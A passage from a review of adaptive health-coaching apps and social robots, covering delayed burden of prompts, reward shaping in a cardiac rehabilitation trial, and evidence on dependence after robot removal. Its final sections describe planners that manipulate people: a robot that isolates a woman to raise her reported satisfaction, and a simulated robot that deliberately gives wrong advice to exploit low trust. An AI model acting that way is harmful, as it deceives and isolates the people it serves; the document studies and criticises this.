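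Suppose b = −0.3 and c = 0.5. If p is the chance that the person complies, one prompt changes engagement by −0.3 + 0.5p on average, so it raises engagement only if p is above 60%. With m = 0, an engaged person at x = 1 complies 73% of the time and gains 0.07 on average from the prompt, while a disengaged person at x = −1 complies 27% of the time and loses 0.17. An app or robot that responds to missed prompts with more prompts would speed up the disengaged person's decline.

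To get realistic numbers, Pulick and colleagues used a micro-randomised trial, which re-randomises each participant's treatment at many decision times. Each hour of the working day, for up to four weeks, 16 people received a prompt to stand, a prompt to move, or nothing. The estimates suggested that prompts lowered engagement, with prompts to move lowering it more than prompts to stand, and that complying raised it.

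The researchers then generated 100 simulated patients and added an invented third prompt that earns no immediate reward but can raise engagement. Their planner, UCB-BOLD, estimates the equation for each patient and solves the Bellman equation with a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain. It came closest to the best possible policy in nearly every setting. Among the patients for whom each method did worst, UCB-BOLD's shortfall was a third to a half of the next best method's. For some other patients, a myopic planner or a simple rule did well enough. The myopic planner did worst when the invented prompt was strong, because it maximizes only immediate reward and that prompt earns none.

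This is good evidence that planning helps if people behave as the equation describes. It does not test whether they do, because the simulated patients follow the same equation that the planner assumes. The researchers also fitted the equation to hourly changes within a working day but ran the simulation in daily steps. The real trial therefore did not measure how engagement carries over from one day to the next, which matters most for a delayed effect.

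### When asking is part of the burden

UCB-BOLD also assumes that the app knows the person's engagement every day, from a daily check-in, which adds to the burden. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, therefore treat the question as an action with its own delayed effects. Each day the program first decides whether to send a survey and then whether to send a walking suggestion. A survey reveals the hidden state exactly, but may lower later engagement. They show that the value of asking has two parts:

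value of asking = effect of asking on later rewards + gain from knowing the state today

Asking a question can reduce later rewards, but knowing the answer never has negative value, because the program could ignore it. Suppose a prompt is worth 1 if a man is in the mood for it and −1 if he is not, and silence is worth 0. If the odds are even, prompting without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth 0.5, because the program can prompt only when he is in the mood. If the program estimates a 90% chance that he is in the mood, prompting without asking is worth 0.8 and asking first is worth 0.9. Asking is then justified only if it reduces later rewards by less than 0.1.

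The program still needs to ask the person about their mood as it learns more about them, because even a perfect model of how moods change cannot determine today's mood.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 42 simulated users, each based on a participant in a study of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. When surveys did no harm, asking every day worked best, and their selective method came close. When surveys did harm, selective asking clearly worked best in some settings, mainly where the person's state changed which action was best, and never asking worked best in others. Never asking did much worse when the researchers removed the evidence available without surveys, such as how often the person went for a walk unprompted. A robot with good passive sensors could therefore ask fewer questions.

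### Twelve decisions and one weekly result

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete treatment of these problems. It describes a learning system for ADAPT, a trial in which cardiac rehabilitation patients will use a phone app and a wristband for 36 weeks. The app can send an activity suggestion twice a day from Monday to Saturday. The suggestions are meant to make patients feel better about being active, on the theory that people who enjoy exercise keep it up. Those feelings are measured by a weekly questionnaire with 12 items, each scored from 1 to 7. The week's 12 decisions about whether to send a suggestion therefore share one result, and in some weeks the app asks only three of the questions or the patient answers none.

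The researchers drew a diagram of what they believe causes what, and it contains two routes from a suggestion to the weekly score:

- Benefit: a suggestion leads to more steps in the next four hours and to a more pleasant expectation of the next activity, which raise the score at the end of the week.
- Burden: a suggestion makes the person less willing to open the app, wear the wristband and fill in the daily survey. The app then seems less useful the following week, which weakens that week's steps and expectations and lowers the score a week later still.

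The harm from a prompt thus appears at least a week after the benefit. A system that judged each suggestion by the steps that followed would measure only the benefit.

Neither the weekly feeling score nor perceived usefulness is always visible, so the system estimates both. For the score it keeps a belief, as a POMDP does, and updates it from whatever the patient has answered and from steps and expectations. For usefulness it uses a fixed formula, which the researchers fitted to an earlier micro-randomised trial of the app:

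usefulness = 0.92 + 0.12 × last week's usefulness + 0.32 × page views + 0.23 × wristband use + 0.91 × daily surveys

Page views are on a standardised scale. The other two measures are the share of days the patient wore the wristband and the share of days they completed the survey. Skipping half the surveys therefore lowers the estimate by about 0.45, and leaving the wristband off on half the days lowers it by about 0.12.

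The researchers also tried including patients' answers to two weekly questions that asked them to rate the app, and whether they completed the weekly survey. The fitted weights for these were zero. This suggests that a system may learn about burden without asking about it, but it does not prove that asking is pointless, because the formula's target was an estimate that drew on the same behaviour.

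The formula depends on the assumption that people skip surveys because the app has become a burden. A heart patient may also skip them because he is in hospital, and the formula would still count his missed surveys as evidence that the app is a burden.

### Moving the reward closer to the action

The standard version of the system learns from the estimated weekly score, Y. It keeps many slightly different estimates of how good it would be to send a suggestion or to send nothing. The share of estimates that favour sending becomes the probability of sending, within limits of 10% and 90%. The system updates the estimates every Monday night. It treats the weekly score as a reward for the last decision of the week, and earlier decisions get credit indirectly as it works backwards from each decision to the one before.

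Reward shaping adds a term for the change in perceived usefulness, E:

shaped reward = Y(next week) + gE(next week) − E(this week)

Suppose g = 0.9 and usefulness is 2.3. If usefulness stays at 2.3, the added term is 0.9 × 2.3 − 2.3 = −0.23. If a week of badly timed prompts lowers it to 1.9, the term is 0.9 × 1.9 − 2.3 = −0.59. The lower term signals the burden to the system immediately, without another week's wait for the feeling score to fall.

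A guessed penalty for each prompt can change which policy is best. Shaping avoids this because the added terms cancel. Over two weeks, with the second week discounted, they add up to:

(gE₂ − E₁) + g(gE₃ − E₂) = g²E₃ − E₁

E₂ cancels out. Over many weeks, the only terms left are the starting value, which no policy can change, and a final term that shrinks towards zero. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, even if the formula for usefulness is poor.

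The shaped reward still arrives once a week for all twelve decisions. Reward redistribution divides it among them, in two steps. Some measures, such as the expected pleasantness of the next activity, exist only once a day, so a regression first estimates how much of each daily value belongs to the morning decision and how much to the afternoon one. A second regression then looks for weights n₁, n₂ and so on that turn the measurements f₁, f₂ and so on around each decision into a reward:

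reward for one decision = n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + n₃f₃ + …

The method chooses the weights so that the twelve rewards in each past week add up as closely as possible to that week's shaped reward. If weeks with more walking after suggestions tend to end with better scores, a suggestion that led to a walk gets more credit than one that did not. The match is only approximate, so redistribution lacks shaping's guarantee. If the measurements are misleading, the system will still learn to optimize them.

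### Thirty-six simulated weeks

Liu and colleagues compared five versions of the system in 200 simulated trials, each with 75 participants modelled on people in the earlier trial. They also simulated an app that never sent suggestions and one that sent them at random half the time. They repeated the comparison with suggestions that had weak, medium and strong effects.

| Version | Weekly discount factor | Total feeling score over 36 weeks |
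|---|---|---|
| Standard, short horizon | 0.5 | Lower than standard learning at 0.9 |
| Standard | 0.9 | No different from random sending |
| With a separate estimate of each week's value | 0.9 | No better than standard, slightly worse when effects were weak |
| With shaping | 0.9 | No different from random sending |
| With shaping and redistribution | 0.9 | Better than random: slightly for weak and medium effects, clearly for strong ones |

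The longer horizon was worth having because a system with a discount factor of 0.5 does not really optimise the 36-week total. At 0.5, a result three weeks later than another counts for an eighth as much, while at 0.9 it counts for 73% as much. But at 0.9 the standard system did no better than a coin toss, because it had hardly learned anything. After 36 weeks it was still sending prompts about half the time, both morning and afternoon.

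The discount factor sets how much weight the system gives a later result, but it doesn't identify which action caused that result. The system has to estimate 27 coefficients from at most 36 weekly scores per participant, some of which are missing.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how hard this is. Suppose each suggestion raises the weekly score by 0.02, and the score also varies by about 0.5 from week to week for other reasons. With random sending, the number of suggestions varies by about 1.7 a week. After 36 weeks, the typical error in the estimated effect of one suggestion is 0.5/(1.7 × √36), or about 0.05. That is more than twice the effect, so the system could easily estimate that suggestions do harm. Raising the discount factor does not reduce this error, and it means the system has to trace effects over more weeks, with more unrelated events in between.

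The steps after each decision are much more informative, because there are 432 decisions in 36 weeks. If a suggestion raises the next four hours' steps by a fifth of their usual variation, the estimate of that effect after 432 decisions will typically be off by about half its size. Redistribution lets the system use this evidence, which shaping alone could not do because it improved the weekly number but gave no information about the twelve decisions behind it.

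Even the best version changed its behaviour only a little. With medium and strong effects, it sent suggestions on an average of about 53% of mornings and 47% of afternoons. The changes were larger for some simulated participants. One responded better in the morning, and by the end the system sent him suggestions on about 71% of mornings and still only half of afternoons. The short-horizon version cut afternoon suggestions to about 42% whether effects were weak or strong, so it was probably not responding to what worked.

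Redistribution may work less well with patients than it did in simulation. The simulator and the learning system share the same diagram of causes, so the steps that earned credit did lead to better scores. Redistribution helped most when the researchers strengthened that causal route. If walking after a prompt does not make real patients feel better about exercise, redistribution will reward the wrong suggestions more strongly than the standard system would.

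Liu and colleagues chose the version with shaping and redistribution for the trial, which they scheduled to start in fall 2026. Their paper has no results from patients using the learning system. Even a patient who began in September 2026 would not finish until about May or June 2027.

### From an app to a robot

A robot designer can reuse much of this. The diagram of benefit and burden would look similar for a robot that suggests a walk, and shaping needs only a running estimate of how welcome the robot is. Sending suggestions at random is a useful comparison for any robot that is said to learn. If ADAPT's standard system had run without this comparison, its designers might have credited learning with whatever the suggestions achieved on their own.

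The app's actions are harder to carry over to a robot. For an app, sending nothing is close to doing nothing, but a robot is part of the person's day even when it is quiet. If it has greeted a woman every morning for a month and then says nothing, she may think it is broken or miss the greeting. Its silence is an action with its own effects, and so is turning towards her or lighting up. In Pulick and colleagues' equation, the quiet robot would need its own value of b, which might be positive or negative. The simulated app that never sends anything also has no obvious counterpart. The closest would be a home without the robot, but taking a robot away can itself affect the person.

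Repetition is also harder to define for a robot. Mintz and colleagues' model depends on identifying when the app repeats a message. A robot that runs on a language model may never use the same sentence twice, yet its user could still be tired of being told to drink water. The designer would have to track the purpose of each remark instead of its wording, and perhaps the voice and the time of day too.

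Questions may work better from a robot than from an app. A survey on a phone is a chore, but "How did you sleep?" from a companion robot is also conversation. The students who worked with Blossom revealed more of their feelings by the last day, which at least suggests that talking about themselves had not worn them out. The delayed effect of asking, in Gao and colleagues' terms, could be positive, in which case the robot should ask more often than an app would. This effect would have to be measured for each kind of question, since a daily question about whether someone has taken their tablets is more like a survey than a chat.

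The number of decisions is the most serious obstacle. At the rate of 41 interactions a day in ElliQ's pilots, a robot would have to divide credit for each weekly questionnaire result among 287 interactions, and this was already difficult with twelve in ADAPT. A robot could make the problem manageable by learning how to make only a few choices, such as whether to suggest a walk after breakfast, and following fixed rules for the rest. It should randomise those few choices to some extent, as ADAPT does, and record something soon afterwards that plausibly leads to the weekly result, such as whether the person put on a coat.

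## Dependence and what happens when the robot is taken away

A robot that learns when to suggest a walk may get a man out of the house more often but leave him less able to set out without a prompt. Dependence can mean losing a skill, becoming emotionally attached to the robot, or seeing less of other people because the robot has taken their place. A person can have any one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

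### What would count as evidence

To show a loss of skill, a researcher has to compare how well the person does the task without the robot now with how well they did it before the robot arrived. If the person has a progressive illness, the researcher also has to estimate how much they would have declined anyway, perhaps from similar people who have no robot.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) lists four things psychologists usually require for attachment. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and becomes distressed when separated from it. Someone who is fond of a robot and says he would miss it may meet none of these criteria. A study of attachment should therefore include a separation and record whom or what people turn to when they are upset.

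A record of visits, calls and shared activities that starts before the robot arrives would show whether the robot replaces human contact. Measuring hours spent with the robot is not enough, because the person may previously have spent those hours watching television.

### A perfect log and a lost skill

Suppose a man can work out which tablets are due today, without help, with probability 0.60. A robot starts telling him every morning. On each day that the robot does the task, his chance of managing alone falls by 3% of its current value. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows what a log can miss:

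chance of managing alone after n days = 0.60 × 0.97ⁿ

After 30 days, his chance of getting his tablets right without the robot is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24. The robot's log shows 30 successes in 30 days but no sign of the decline, because he never tried the task by himself. If the robot breaks down on day 31, he will get his tablets right on about one morning in four, down from three in five a month earlier.

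Even a planner with a long horizon would miss this unless its model included his unaided skill as a state variable. It would also have to withhold help on some mornings, because it can observe that skill only when he tries on his own.

The robot may also protect his skill if it lets him try first and steps in only when he gets it wrong. He would still get the right tablets every day, but at first the robot would do the task on only 40% of mornings. Under the same 3% rule, his chance of choosing correctly without help after 30 days would be about 0.38 instead of 0.24, and higher still if practice rebuilds the skill. The log would now record how often he managed alone, which the designer needs to know.

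Most of the evidence that too much help makes people less capable comes from care given by humans. *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence* describes "excess disability", in which low expectations of people with dementia leave them fewer chances to do what they still can. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, staff in Chinese care homes said that residents who had received extensive help for a long time had grown used to it and lacked the confidence to start doing things for themselves again. A robot that always steps in could plausibly cause the same loss of readiness and ability. But the care-home evidence consists of staff impressions, and the causation could also run the other way, since frailer residents get more help.

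### Taking Qrobot away

The most direct test of removing a social robot is *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9. The children had used Qrobot, a commercial penguin-shaped desktop robot, for no more than three months. The robot talks, tells stories, runs quizzes and asks children to name the emotions in pictures. The researchers randomly chose 20 families to keep it and 20 to put it out of sight and reach for eight weeks. They had usable results at the end for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 whose families put it away.

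| Outcome (who supplied it) | Robot kept, start to end | Robot removed, start to end | Effect size at the end | Group that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 | 1.75 (0.99 to 2.51) | Removed |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes (child) | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 | 1.08 (0.39 to 1.77) | Removed |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 | 0.90 (0.22 to 1.57) | Removed |
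| Anxiety (guardian) | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 | 0.92 (0.24 to 1.59) | Kept |
| Anxiety and depression (child) | 64.0 to 40.2 | 69.2 to 68.8 | 2.30 (1.47 to 3.13) | Kept |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' final averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The 95% confidence intervals, shown in brackets, are wide because the groups were small.

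Children who kept the robot, Qrobot, became calmer, while those whose robot was taken away became more interested in people and better at reading emotions. Their guardians' accounts were consistent with these scores. One boy who still had his robot retreated to a corner with it when guests came. Another could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. A third boy began bringing picture books to his mother and asking her to read in his third week without the robot. Difficulty using the robot does not explain the results, since the children who kept it rated its ease of use at 98 out of 100.

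The trial still can't show that Qrobot replaced human company, because the robot keeps no usage logs and the researchers did not measure how the children divided their time. In the families without the robot, 11 of 18 guardians reported more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and 9 reported more tablet or television time. Extra attention from parents might explain much of the improvement. If parents always give more attention when the robot is gone, that improvement is a normal effect of removing it, but a busier family might give the child a tablet instead.

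Guardians supplied three of the five measures, and they also knew which group they were in. Those who had just put the robot away may have watched more closely for signs of sociability. The eye test is less open to this problem because the children took it themselves, and its results were in the same direction. The groups were also imperfectly matched. The children who lost the robot had a longer history of autism, averaging 21 months against 15, although adjusting for this and for age did not change the main conclusions. About a third of the final gap in guardian-rated anxiety existed at the start.

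A harder problem is that every child had used Qrobot before the trial. The robot may have been holding them back, or they may have learned something from it that they began to use with people once it was gone. If they did learn from it, a few months with the robot followed by removal would be better than never having one. Telling these explanations apart would require a third group of children who had never had the robot.

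*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) clearly reports the same trial. The guardians' stories, the participant codes and the final scores of the children who kept the robot all match, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. However, their figures for the other group differ. *Beyond Usability* reports 21 children instead of 18, and a final social motivation score of 37.2 instead of 41.2. The lower score would reduce the effect size from 1.75 to about 1.3. The 21 is probably a mistake, because the paper's own test statistic is consistent only with 18 children. *Beyond Usability* also cites a paper on motivation in sport as the source of its social motivation scale. The result has the same direction in both papers, but its size isn't reliable until the researchers explain the differences.

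Removing the robot caused little lasting distress. One guardian said that the child asked a few times where it was and adapted after about a week, and average anxiety among the children whose robots were removed hardly changed. But anxiety fell among the other children, and missing that benefit is a real loss for an anxious autistic child. A family could reasonably decide to keep the robot for that reason.

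### Do people become attached?

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) tested whether older adults in two retirement villages grew attached to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper told each resident about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds in eight sessions over four weeks. An experimenter secretly controlled when it moved on to the next line. The analysis included 14 people aged 61 to 90. For ten of them, Pepper showed emotion through its voice and movements in half the sessions. The other four met only a neutral version.

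Participants filled in a nine-item attachment questionnaire after the fourth session, after the eighth, and at a later meeting without the robot. Average attachment did not change significantly over time or differ significantly between the emotional and neutral versions. Five people scored low, seven medium and two high. The two high scorers averaged about 4.1 out of 5 and stayed high throughout.

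This is reassuring about short, scheduled sessions. But each session lasted five to eight minutes, so nobody spent much more than an hour with Pepper in total. The first questionnaire came after four sessions and would have missed any attachment that formed quickly. Four people said they would miss the robot, and two of them had scored low on the questionnaire, so a low score does not mean that someone won't miss it. The abstract suggests that older adults may not become distressed if someone takes the robot away, but a study of 14 people who never lived with it is weak evidence for that.

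Years at home can produce stronger feelings. *The robot that stayed* describes interviews with 19 families who still had a children's robot they no longer used regularly. Twelve described it as part of their emotional world, and a nine-year-old called it a kind of little brother and said he would be sad if it were gone. Families who keep an old robot are probably fonder of it than families who throw it out. The interviewed families' affection had also outlasted their use of the robot, so it was not dependence in the sense of needing the robot in order to cope.

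The review that Dolan reports on, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, covers 12 studies of robots and chatbots. It concludes that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers identify problematic use by loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm. Using a robot every day for comfort does not by itself meet any of these criteria.

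A lack of evidence for attachment does not show that users don't become attached. The reviewers also lost the records of their original search and do not present their 12 studies as a complete set. Designers would do well to avoid calling users addicted, but still prepare for the two in 14 who may react badly when a robot is removed. Van Maris and colleagues prepared on a small scale by giving each participant a photograph with Pepper and a contact in case they wanted to see it again.

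### Two years of posts by chatbot users

There are longer records of chatbot use than of robot use, though chatbots lack a robot's physical presence in the home. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit users who wrote about Replika, a companion chatbot. They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first contributed to a Replika forum. For comparison, they used people with similar earlier posts who discussed general chatbots, voice assistants or neither. The analysis included almost 2,000 Replika users, according to the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset.

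After they joined, the Replika users wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief than the comparison groups. Their posts also contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In separate interviews, 18 users of companion chatbots described emotional support and a safe place to practice difficult conversations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from other people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Verkkouutiset that such companions gradually make human relationships seem harder, until people stop keeping in touch.

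The posts do not record calls or visits, so that last step is an interpretation. People may also start using Replika because their lives are getting worse. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) raises this objection to earlier research on companion apps. Matching people on their earlier posts reduces the problem but can't remove it, because someone whose wife dies may download the app the same week. Several interviewees said they turned to the chatbot when they were lonely or grieving. Joining a forum where people discuss loneliness could also change what someone writes.

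All 18 interviewees were 50 or younger, and this evidence did not involve robots, but it gives robot researchers a reason to track people's contact with other people for a year or more.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a study of 25 users of the chatbot Replika in which updates and technical faults damaged trust and led to grief over the lost bond. A software update can therefore take away a companion even when the user still has the device. The same could happen with a talking robot whose personality depends on a company's servers.

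### Giving the least help that works

Care staff already try to limit dependence by giving the least help that gets the task done. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Function-Focused Care Education for Nursing Home Practitioners*, nurses describe prompting a resident through a meal one step at a time ("It's a spoon", "Pick it up") instead of feeding them.

COACH, the handwashing system, automates this kind of prompting with audio or video, but the person still does every step with their own hands. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested it with six people with moderate-to-severe dementia, in alternating periods without and with the device. According to a later review, *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, the participants completed 11% more steps on their own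 with COACH and had 60% fewer interactions with professional carers.

"On their own" here means without a carer, since the device was prompting them. The result shows that COACH took over part of the carer's work, which is valuable, but not that anyone got better at washing their hands. The design could also reveal whether they did, because the researchers took the device away and then brought it back. People who did worse in the second period without COACH than in the first had either lost some skill or become more ill, while those who did better had probably learned something. But the averages for each participant combine the two periods, so readers can't compare them.

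Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction*, build the preference for light help into a robot's reward. Their robot carer works only in simulation, with a simulated person with dementia who has to do tasks such as finding three items on a shopping list. At each step the robot can choose one of four levels of help:

| Help | Example | Charge when the person completes a step |
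|---|---|---|
| None | Silence | 0 |
| Encouragement | "Keep at it" | 1 |
| A cue | "Is there anything missing?" | 3 |
| An instruction | "Check the recipe again" | 5 |

Completing a step earns the robot 50 points before the deduction. The robot also loses 5 points whenever the person is angry and 1 point each for forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement. With a discount factor of 0.95, it learned to encourage an angry person and to instruct one who was both forgetful and confused. It earned about 140 points per shopping trip, compared with 70 for a robot that chose actions at random.

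Even with these penalties, the best policy still gave a cue when the simulated person had none of the four problems. Completing a step requires being free of all four, and a cue raises this person's chance of being free of them at the next step from 37% to 76%. The penalty of 3 for giving a cue is small compared with the reward of 50. A designer who wants the robot to wait would need a larger penalty or a more capable simulated person.

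The penalties for helping are also guesses, like those for pushing a man to go for a walk. Nothing carries over from one simulated shopping trip to the next, so the simulated person never loses a skill through being helped, and the designer can't use the simulation to decide whether the penalty for an instruction should be 5 points or 25. The researchers plan to test the robot with people who have Alzheimer's disease. They should compare it with a fixed rule such as "wait, then cue, then instruct", which is much harder to beat than random choice.

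A child can come to depend on a robot tutor's hints. To limit this, the robot can ask the child to attempt a problem first, delay the hint, or allow only two hints per problem. A fixed limit is easy to check, but it treats a stuck child the same as one who is clicking through hints to reach the answer. A softer approach is a reward that favours giving no help, as in Andriella and colleagues' memory-game robot. With any of these methods, the child's score during the lesson includes the effect of the hints, so a better measure is whether the child can solve a similar problem the next day without hints.

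### Fading the help

Planned fading reduces the robot's help in stages. For robots like Qrobot, Meng and colleagues suggest shorter sessions and pauses that encourage the child to go to a person. Each activity could end with a task such as telling a parent what the child noticed about a face. The robot could also start a breathing exercise and then let the parent take over, which might keep some of the calming effect. These proposals are based on the trial, but it removed the robot all at once and so did not test fading.

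A fading schedule could follow the calendar or the person's performance. The calendar is simpler, but it will take help away even from someone who still needs it. For the man with the tablets, a robot might move from telling him what is due today to asking him, and then to waiting until he has tried before it helps. If he gets two mornings out of three wrong, it would go back a step. This works only if the robot or someone else can check the tablets.

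### Testing with the robot absent

A single morning without the robot is weak evidence of whether the man's skill has fallen, because even at his original skill of 0.60 he would fail on four mornings in ten. Testing him on five mornings is more useful. He has a 9% chance of succeeding at most once if his skill is still 0.60, and a 65% chance if it has fallen to 0.24. A score of zero or one out of five is therefore a strong warning, but a better score does not rule out a serious loss. Repeating the test every month or two would give a clearer picture, if someone also ran it before the robot arrived.

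He should not take the wrong tablets for the sake of a measurement. A carer can let him lay out his tablets and then correct any mistakes before he swallows them. For tasks too dangerous to test even this way, the researcher could substitute a harmless task that uses the same skill.

Silencing the robot is somewhat different from taking it away, because the user may wait for it to speak or take its silence to mean that nothing is due. A household that might face both a malfunction and the robot's removal should therefore test both, silencing the robot to simulate the first and taking it away to simulate the second.

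Detecting changes in human contact takes a longer absence. The boy who brought picture books to his mother started doing so in the third week without Qrobot, so a one-week test would have missed this. Families should know beforehand how long the absence will last and be able to end it early. In the Qrobot trial, families could pause if a child's distress persisted.

### When lasting dependence may be the right result

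All of this assumes that managing without the robot is a realistic aim, which it may not be for a person with progressive dementia. Withdrawing prompts from someone who can no longer remember to eat lunch withholds help, like asking a person with failing sight to practise without glasses.

Much of this objection is right. Reliance that the illness has made necessary is not dependence in the strict sense. One participant in the COACH study, who scored 4 out of 30 on a standard test of mental state, completed an average of 0.38 of the five handwashing steps alone and 1.33 with the device. Carers had to step in about 15 times per handwash with or without it. This participant had almost no independence to protect, so fading out the prompts would have achieved nothing.

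But people with the same diagnosis differ widely. Another participant, who scored 15 on the same test, already completed 4.95 of the five steps without COACH. Prompts could help this person very little, and if constant prompting weakened the habit, the person could lose much of this ability. The risk is "excess disability", in which a person becomes less able than the illness alone would make them.

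Timing matters even when the decline is certain. Suppose the man's illness alone would lower his chance of managing his tablets by 0.5% of its current value each day. It would fall from 0.60 to 0.24 in about six months. If the robot does the task and his chance falls by 3% a day instead, it reaches 0.24 in about one month. He takes the right tablets every day, but loses about five months in which he could still have done part of the job himself. That is probably worth it for heart medication, but it would not be for choosing his clothes, where a mistake does no harm. The next section discusses who should decide how much dependence is acceptable.

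A robot that someone will depend on permanently must also remain available. If the man will never again manage his tablets alone, a flat battery or a bankrupt manufacturer becomes a medical risk. His household needs someone who can take over the same morning, with an up-to-date list of his tablets that is also kept outside the robot.

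## Choosing a goal when the robot can change the person

Someone has to decide how much dependence is acceptable, and the designer often does so without noticing, by choosing the planner's reward. A planner that predicts how its actions will change a person can also choose actions to produce those changes. If the reward is higher when a woman is lonelier or less sure of herself, an effective planner will choose actions that make her so.

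The walking robot behaved more considerately when it planned further ahead, because pushing reduced the goodwill it needed later. In another invented example, planning further ahead has the opposite effect. Each month, a robot spends the evenings either keeping a woman company or suggesting that she ring a friend, and its reward is her satisfaction that month. At first she prefers her friends. After a month of the robot's company, she has lost touch with them and finds ringing them a strain.

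| Her satisfaction per month | Robot keeps her company | Robot suggests a friend |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 5 |
| After a month of the robot's company | 8 | 1 |

A robot that plans one month ahead suggests a friend. Over n months, suggestions earn 5n and company earns 2 + 8(n − 1). The totals are equal at two months, and company earns more over any longer period. Over a year, company earns 90 and suggestions earn 60. A robot that plans that far ahead would isolate her without being told to, and she would truthfully report that she was content.

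Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why a longer planning horizon can either strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and leaves more time for them to produce rewards, but it also makes the system account for their later harms. Clickbait, for example, gains clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted recommender chooses it. They also study simple problems in which the system can change a person's preferences once and permanently. They prove that if the changed person is on average easier to satisfy, a planner that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at the time will always make the change, given a long enough horizon.

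### A robot that lowers trust on purpose

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a planner doing something similar with trust. Their study is a simulation with no human participants. A person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. The cost of each outcome combines injury and lost time:

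| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

With these costs, the gear is worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

Trust follows the Beta model, with a gain of 10 for each correct recommendation and 20 for each wrong one. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to their mean trust. What they do the rest of the time depends on the model of behaviour:

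- Disuse: the person ignores the robot and goes by an intelligence report from before the mission. If the report gives a 30% chance of a threat, they wear the gear 30% of the time.
- Reverse psychology: the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Under reverse psychology, a person whose trust is 0.2 does the opposite of what the robot recommends eight times in ten. To get them to wear the gear, the robot should advise against it. That advice usually turns out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the person even more predictable. For this planner, a trust of 0.2 is about as useful as 0.8. A trust of 0.5 is the least useful, because the person is then equally likely to follow or reject any recommendation.

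When trust is at 0.5, the robot can move it away from 0.5 faster by lowering it than by raising it, because failures count double. If a and b are both 50, one correct recommendation raises mean trust to 0.55 and one wrong recommendation lowers it to 0.42. The best policy therefore gives bad advice on purpose even when trust is slightly above 0.5.

The disuse model removes this incentive because a robot has no influence on a person who ignores it. But this result depends on the robot being better informed than the person. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the intelligence report, rather than the robot's own scan, as the truth, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

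Their remedy for the manipulation is a bonus for gaining trust, which the robot earns at site k if its recommendation proves correct:

bonus = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

This is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. The early bonuses lead the robot to build high trust, and once trust is high, the task reward alone keeps it giving good advice. At the last site, a robot facing a distrustful person still recommends the opposite of what it has found.

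The table shows averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate scanner and an initial trust of 0.33.

| Robot assumes | Person actually follows | Bonus | Total cost | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | No | 768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | Yes | 833 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | No | 809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | Yes | 763 | 0.35 |
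| Disuse | Disuse | No | 711 | 0.48 |

If a person who distrusts the robot actually does the opposite of what it recommends, manipulation works, and the bonus worsens the mission score by 65 points. If the person ignores the robot instead, manipulation backfires, and the bonus recovers about half of the loss. When initial trust is 0.67 and the person does the opposite, the bonus worsens the score by only 3 points and raises final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

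The bonus only partly solves the problem. Final trust reaches 0.35 with it, but 0.48 with the robot that assumes disuse and so has no incentive to mislead anyone. Changing the robot's model of the person raised final trust more than changing its reward did.

It is also unclear how many people would treat a robot this way. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on each other. A home robot might still learn that one stubborn man does the opposite of what it says, and tell him it is too cold for a walk to get him out of the house. He would go for his walk, but the robot's weather reports would be false. The table-clearing robot that dropped bottles on purpose had the same fault, since it too manipulated trust to change what a person did. A care robot should influence trust only by being right, admitting mistakes and making clear how sure it is.

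### Why trust is a poor reward

The bonus in the simulation works because the robot can earn it only by giving correct advice, so it effectively rewards accuracy. A home robot rewarded for high trust scores on a questionnaire could raise them by flattering its user or hiding its errors. A woman who trusts the robot completely will also stop checking the label on the bottle.

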